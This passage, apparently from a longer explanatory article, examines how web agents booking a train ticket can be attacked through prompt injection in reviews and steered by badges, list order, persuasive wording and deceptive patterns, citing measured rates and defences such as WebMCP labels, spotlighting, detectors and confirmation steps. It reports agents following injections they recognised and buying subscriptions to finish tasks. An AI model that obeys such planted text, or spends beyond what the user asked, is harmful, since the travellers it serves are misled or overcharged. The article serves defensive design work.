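| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

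Part of the increase comes from simply trying more often. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, then $k$ attempts would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For GPT-5.5, a success rate of 0.49% per attempt would grow to 27% over 64 attempts through repetition alone. The measured rate was 65%, so rewriting the attack mattered more than repeating it. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 73%, but the attackers reached only 31%, presumably because no version of the attack worked on some tasks.

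The researchers measured these rates on models in a sandbox, not on finished products with their own filters. Some of the strongest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, faced only the original injections and not the adaptive test. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which competes with several of the companies whose models they tested. But the attacker's advantages are realistic enough, since anyone can subscribe to an agent, copy the railway's page and practise on the copy before posting the review.

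An attacker may also not need to practise, because if 10,000 agents read the same review, a success rate of 0.5% would mislead about 50 of them. At the railway, the most likely result is bad advice, such as a claim that no refundable tickets are left, because every model was easier to trick into giving a false answer than into taking an action.

### What the railway can do

The railway's best protection is to keep reviews away from agents that don't need them. An agent can buy the €74 ticket without reading any, so `search_fares` should return only facts that the railway itself supplies. Reviews can have their own tool:

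```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "read_reviews",
  description: "Returns travellers' reviews of one train. Not needed to find or buy a ticket.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { train_id: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["train_id"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true, untrustedContentHint: true },
  async execute({ train_id }) {
    const reviews = await getReviews(train_id);
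    showReviews(reviews);    // the traveller sees the same text
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: JSON.stringify(reviews) }] };
  }
});
```

The `untrustedContentHint` label warns the agent that outsiders wrote the result. Google Chrome recommends it for any tool that returns user-written or external content. The tool's description is fixed text from the railway's own developers. If the railway generated it from, say, the titles of partners' offers, a partner could write instructions into it. For the same reason, the railway should check any outside script that can register tools on its page.

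Google Chrome also suggests limits of 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for each result. These limits leave less room for elaborate attacks, but a malicious instruction can fit in one sentence. According to a proposal in WebMCP's own security document, a length limit "would not fully solve" the problem.

Showing agents and people the same content makes attacks easier to find. The railway can strip invisible text and formatting from reviews before it publishes them, and generate its Markdown copies from the visible page. Customers can then report any strange reviews they see. The railway can also scan new reviews automatically. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for leading models. A false alarm does little harm at this stage, because an employee can check the review before it goes online.

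Some injections will get through, and others will reach the agent from sites the railway doesn't control. The railway should ask the traveller for fresh authorisation before any action with serious consequences. The agent works in a session the traveller opened earlier, so being logged in doesn't show that the traveller wants a particular purchase. Before taking a payment, changing an email address or sending a refund to a different bank account, the railway can send the details to the traveller's phone and wait for approval there. The agent can't give that approval unless it also controls the phone. The railway should keep these requests rare, as with other permission requests.

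The railway can also set `consequentialHint` on `buy_ticket`, which lets the agent or browser ask for confirmation, but hints aren't binding. MCP has had similar labels since March 2025, including ones for read-only and destructive tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents them as a way for servers to describe their own tools, so a dishonest server can label its tools falsely.

### What only the agent's maker can do

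The railway can't see what the agent read on other sites, and it can't make the agent respect a label. Google Chrome (2026) addresses those problems in separate advice for developers of agents. Some of its measures work by fixed rules. The harness can restrict the agent to websites the task requires, which would stop it from entering the passenger's details on an unrelated site. It can also reject tool results above a set length and ask the user before an important action.

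Under this advice, developers should also assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise. A malicious site could therefore label a purchase as read-only and perhaps avoid the confirmation. It would be safer to believe an unfamiliar site's labels only when they call for more caution.

Other measures depend on a model's judgement. With "spotlighting", the harness wraps outside text in tags such as `<untrusted>` and tells the model to treat everything inside as data. An attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the review and appear to end the untrusted part. The harness can prevent this by encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into letters, digits and a few symbols and uses about 33% more tokens. The model must still decode and read the review, so it can follow the instruction hidden there.

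A classifier can check a page for injections before the agent sees it, but false alarms limit its use. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, this classifier would stop the agent on about 140 clean pages for every real attack. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged fewer than 5% of clean pages, but its scores imply that it missed at least a fifth of the attacks. The researchers' own detector did better, wrongly flagging 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages, though they trained and tested it on parts of the same collection.

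Recognising an attack also doesn't stop a model from obeying it. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it when the researchers asked it to look for one. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. Sonnet 5's figure is much higher than the 2.1% in the table above, probably because this study used a model to judge whether the agent had followed the injection, while the adaptive test checked whether the attack had reached a fixed goal.

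A "critic", a second model that checks the agent's proposed tool call against the traveller's request, avoids some of this by never reading the page. If the traveller asked for a refundable ticket under €80 and the agent proposes a €95 first-class seat, the critic can block the call. But it would allow a €74 refundable ticket on a worse train that a review promoted, because that ticket fits the request. If the agent only gives false advice, there may be no tool call to check.

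The agent's maker therefore needs the railway's label to avoid guessing which paragraphs are reviews, and the label has no effect without the maker's filters and confirmations.

### WebMCP and text that is easy to read

Google's developers have placed most of the responsibility on agents. The Decoder's *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database* reports that one of them said defending against prompt injection was each agent's job, not the interface's. In a discussion with W3C TAG in August, Dominic Farolino argued that no web interface could stop an agent from reading its user's email and putting personal information into the wrong site. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, agreed with much of this but said that adding WebMCP to browsers before such problems are solved would make matters worse.

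The WebMCP draft is fairly open about what it leaves undone. *Add security and privacy questionnaire*, victorhuangwq's proposed answers to the W3C's security questions, describes the risk of tools that make purchases as "not WebMCP-specific". One reviewer asked that the answers state plainly, if so, that the design doesn't defend against this risk. Another contributor thought strong binding rules might be difficult but wanted hints that help agents manage risky actions. The security document also proposes a shared set of test attacks that every implementation would have to withstand. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that passing such a test would prove little, because models that resisted fixed attacks often failed when the attacker could revise the text.

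Supporters and critics disagree about whether WebMCP makes injection easier. Search Engine Journal warns that it gives attackers "a clean, structured delivery route" through tools that a site publishes on purpose. Idan Levin of nekuda argues that an agent takes in more untrusted text when it has to read whole pages to find its next action than when it calls a tool. Both can be right, depending on what the tool returns. A `search_fares` result with three fares exposes the agent to less outside text than the full page. But if a result includes the latest reviews, an attacker's text in one of them reaches the model without the menus and advertisements that might have distracted it.

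The same applies to other ways of simplifying a page. On the visible page, a border, a username and a row of stars show that a paragraph is a customer's review. A Markdown copy or a flattened accessibility tree may drop those cues and leave the paragraph next to the railway's own text. Chen and colleagues found that detection in Markdown fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for some subtle attacks, such as those that pose as the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore earlier instructions. If the railway simplifies its pages for agents, it should keep the author's name and a label such as "Customer review" on each review.

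## Designs that steer an agent's choices

A website can influence an agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to buy a train ticket from Ghent to Cologne for under €80. A booking site offers two refundable tickets for the same train. The railway sells one for €74, and a reseller sells the other for €79 and pays the site a commission. The site lists the reseller's ticket first and marks it "Top pick". An agent that buys this ticket has followed the traveller's instruction, but the traveller has paid €5 more for the same journey.

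### Whose interest the agent serves

Rankings and badges can help an agent. If a travel site gives its "Top pick" badge to the ticket with the fewest complaints, it makes sense for the agent to follow it. But the site's interests conflict with the traveller's when it earns more from one ticket than another. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents under this kind of conflict by holding the user's decision fixed, varying the site's incentives, and measuring whether the agent still reaches the best outcome for the user.

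The agent may also belong to the seller. MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* calls this a "bowling-shoe" agent, because customers use it without owning it, and the seller has a reason to design it in the seller's favour. The alternative is for shoppers to bring their own agent.

A seller's assistant can persuade people to choose sponsored products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, and people chose them much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search results. However, when offered a dollar in place of their book, people in the chatbot group weren't significantly less likely to keep it, so the experiments don't show that the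 persuasion left them with books they valued less. An assistant can also steer choices through the questions it asks; for example, the railway's own chatbot could ask about seats and meals but never about refunds.

### Positions, prices and badges

Agents that work for the shopper can still be steered by the page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation shop that showed an agent eight products at a time. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's appeal, $U_j$:

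$$U_j = \beta_{pos} + \beta_{badge} + \beta_{price}\ln(price_j) + \beta_{rev}\ln(reviews_j) + \beta_{rat}\,rating_j + \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the appeal of the product itself and $\varepsilon_j$ is random variation. A feature worth $\beta$ multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the product by $e^{\beta}$. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge was worth 1.06, which nearly triples the odds. The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

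| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Labels warning of scarce stock had little effect or slightly put the agents off.

By the same estimates, a seller can multiply the price of a badged ticket by $e^{\beta_{badge}/|\beta_{price}|}$ before the badge's advantage disappears. For Claude Sonnet 4 the factor is 1.92, so the model would be as likely to choose a badged ticket at €77 as the same ticket at €40 without the badge. Both prices are within the traveller's limit.

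Position mattered about as much for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Moving an item from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price with those two models, but only a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best position also varied. Claude Sonnet 4 chose items in the middle of the top row more often than items in its left corner.

These preferences persisted when the agents received a plain JSON list instead of a visual page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The order of results from a tool such as `search_fares` can therefore influence the choice. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When they were also told to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but still favoured certain positions to some extent.

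### Descriptions written to win the agent

Allouah and colleagues also gave sellers an AI assistant. It received the page, one product's features and every product's market share, then rewrote that product's description without inventing features. The researchers repeated the same 200 shuffled trials with the new description.

The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the change wasn't statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product and model. Some of the significant changes were large, such as 21.8 points for a mouse pad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

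A better description can help the buyer, for instance by stating a refund fee that the old one left out. But in the experiment the product stayed the same and only one seller rewrote its text at a time, so it can't show what happens when every seller does. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites earlier work on more aggressive tactics, in which sellers wrote page content to promote their own products and discredit their rivals'. As more sellers did this, AI search assistants recommended all of their products less often.

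Buecheler and colleagues measured how large a price increase a single sentence in a product listing can offset. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from about €1 to €14 on a €65 ticket.

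Some of this influence may be reasonable, since a product's popularity can be evidence of its quality. But that doesn't explain why "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" commanded one of the largest premiums, when "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" gives the same information. The study mainly used GPT-4o, which is now old, so its method will probably stay useful longer than its figures.

### The first offer received

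Agents may also negotiate with other agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation, had customers' agents look for restaurants and contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an offer. They scored each purchase as

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, and $F$ is 1 if the order includes everything requested and 0 otherwise. An agent that pays for a meal without the requested outdoor seating therefore loses the whole price.

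When a perfect search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

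The strongest bias was towards whichever business replied first. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in one case GPT-4.1 chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third.

An agent that takes the first acceptable offer harms the traveller only when a later offer is better. If a reseller's server offers a €79 ticket one second before the railway offers one at €74, the traveller pays €5 more. This habit also rewards companies for investing in faster replies rather than lower fares.

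### Deceptive patterns

A deceptive pattern deliberately misleads or obstructs users, which goes beyond presenting a product favorably. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks, each containing an avoidable deceptive pattern. They generated 600 of the tasks and copied 100 from real websites. On versions of the generated tasks without the patterns, the agents succeeded at least 98.7% of the time.

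For comparison, 200 people did the same kinds of task without a warning about the patterns. The table shows how often the pattern worked on the 600 generated tasks, with a railway example of each type:

| Pattern | Railway example | People | GPT-5 | o3 with browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Insurance already in the basket | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Urgency | "This fare expires in 2:00" | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
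| Misdirection | A bright "Upgrade" button beside a faint "Continue" | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Social proof | "214 people chose first class today" | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| Obstruction | Pop-ups in the way of the cheapest fare | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
| Forced action | A sign-up form with an inconspicuous "Skip" link | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| All | | 31.0% | 70.8% | 59.6% |

People resisted claims about other customers far better than the agents did, but they were about as bad as the agents at noticing something already in the basket.

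Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. The patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% with the smallest of four Qwen-2.5-VL models to 73.7% with the largest, and from 37.6% to 71.2% when they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more. In one trial, Gemini with little reasoning dismissed a "SECURE IT NOW!" pop-up as marketing. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a possible sign of a good product.

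Part of the trend has a simpler explanation, which is that the smallest Qwen model probably failed some tasks before the pattern could work. It completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in at least about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the pattern. The trend also has exceptions. More reasoning made no difference to o3, and GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o (70.8% against 78.5%, where lower is better).

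*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern and recorded separately whether an agent's reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether its actions avoided it. Agents often missed the manipulation, and even those that noticed it tended to put finishing the task ahead of avoiding it. People failed for other reasons, such as habit and mental shortcuts. Human supervision improved the agents' results but didn't prevent every failure.

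### What agents do with advertisements

Agents ignore many advertisements because they don't recognise them as something to click. *Machine-Readable Ads* tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, using the browser-use harness. When the "Order now" button was only part of a banner's image, no agent clicked it in 30 runs. With a real HTML button on top of the image, agents clicked a side banner in 19 of 30 runs, always the one on the left. A line of text placed off the screen led to clicks in 29 of 30.

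The study recommends such hidden text to advertisers as a way of reaching agents without disturbing people, but the traveller can't check it.

Although indifferent to banners, the agents often spent money to complete a task. When researchers asked them to enter a prize draw that required a newspaper subscription, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought one in all ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven. None of them subscribed just to read an article behind a paywall. They seem to have treated the payment as part of the task whenever the page linked the two. Across the tasks that let them choose a subscription, Claude bought the cheapest in 24 of 30 purchases, while Gemini bought the most expensive in 20 of 27.

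### Which effects have shrunk

An option's position in a list seems to affect agents' choices less than it used to, at least for models that reason before they choose. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of opening a listing less than it did for people. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found little position bias in most models and more in people. Even in 2025, the leading models in Magentic Marketplace chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results.

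The updated version of Allouah and colleagues' paper, however, reports that agents have improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but still have strong position biases, which change from one model version to the next. These findings are compatible if reasoning helps an agent find a clearly best product, but its choice between close alternatives still depends on their position. Agents running on a cheap, fast setting may also show more of the old behaviour.

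In a later poster, the same group (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Endorsement badges from the shop still made the models more likely to choose a product, and "Sponsored" labels still made them less likely to.

The evidence on persuasive text is mixed. In Microsoft's simulation, invented awards and popularity claims won extra business from small open models but barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. But *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) reports that text designed to promote one item in a list of seven steered newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning made little or no difference for most models.

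Deceptive patterns worked less often in newer tests than in DECEPTICON. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) introduced WebDecept, a test shop with misleading pop-ups, banners and items that appear in the basket without any action by the agent. In a later study of defences, the patterns worked in 9.5% to 38.1% of cases on average, depending on the system. The tasks differ from DECEPTICON's, so the lower rates don't prove that agents have improved.

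### Reducing the influence

A site that wants agents to compare its tickets fairly can put everything relevant to the price in fixed fields:

```json
{
  "id": "flex-0914",
  "seller": "Example Railway",
  "total_eur": 74.00,
  "refundable": true,
  "cancellation_fee_eur": 5.00,
  "paid_placement": false
}
```

The total should include every compulsory fee. The harness can then use ordinary code to remove tickets that aren't refundable or cost too much, and sort the rest by price. It can also remove the badges before the model sees the list. This method would have found the €74 ticket whatever the booking site put first. It's less useful for choosing a hotel or a pair of shoes, because quality is hard to record in a data field. A dishonest site can enter a false total, so the harness should compare that total with the amount at checkout.

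No list order is completely neutral, because something has to come first. Sorting by price at least gives the advantage to the cheapest ticket, and the site can state the rule. Shuffling spreads the advantage among sellers over many customers, but each agent may still favour whatever is at the top of its own list. A harness could show the model the same options in two orders and, if the model's choice changes, ask the traveller. When offers arrive one at a time, the harness could hold them until a deadline and present them together.

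Labeling a product as sponsored only modestly reduces how often agents choose it. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply that if Claude Sonnet 4 chooses a product 10% of the time in the second row, paying to move it to the first row would raise this to about 23%, even with the "Sponsored" label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move would raise it from 10% to about 11%. The label is still useful because a harness can act on it, for example by moving paid results back to their unpaid position. But the label reduces sales, so sites have a reason to omit it unless someone requires it.

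Warnings and filters help agents deal with deceptive patterns. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, agents completed 23.4% of tasks without a defence, 42.6% when their instructions explained the patterns, and 58.3% when a second model pointed out suspicious elements. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) presents Veer, a defence that changes the page's state before the agent acts. With Veer, only one of 315 configurations on WebDecept ended in a deceptive outcome. Veer hasn't yet been tested against sellers who design their pages to get around it.

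Randomized tests can show whether these designs work. An auditor gives an agent two identical tickets, puts the badge on each equally often and shows each first equally often. If the auditor only alternates the order, an agent that always picks the first ticket will choose each one half the time and look impartial. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) swaps the names of sources and keeps their content fixed. The same method would show whether an agent prefers a well-known reseller to the railway. Auditors need to repeat such tests after each model update.

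### Deceiving an agent under consumer law

Researchers have so far mostly pointed out a gap in the law. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* calls for regulators to extend consumer protection to purchases made through agents and to decide who is accountable for those purchases. *Machine-Readable Ads* discusses the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, which require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. That doesn't help a customer whose own agent has been misled by a shop.

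Ordinary consumer law may cover part of the problem. The test in the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices is whether a practice is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. A false "Only 1 seat left" would mislead a person as well as an agent, so regulators could presumably treat it as they always have. The test is harder to apply to practices that affect only agents, such as off-screen text or a badge that most people would ignore. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, American appeals judges called an agent the customer's tool. This suggests that deceiving the agent is a way of deceiving the customer, but the judges were interpreting a law against hacking.

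Travellers in the EU have a clearer right if the site adds insurance through a pre-ticked box. The Consumer Rights Directive entitles customers to a refund of extras sold this way, including those sold with train tickets, and it shouldn't matter that an agent left the box ticked. But to make any complaint, the traveller has to know what the page showed the agent, so the harness should save the agent's trajectory with the receipt.
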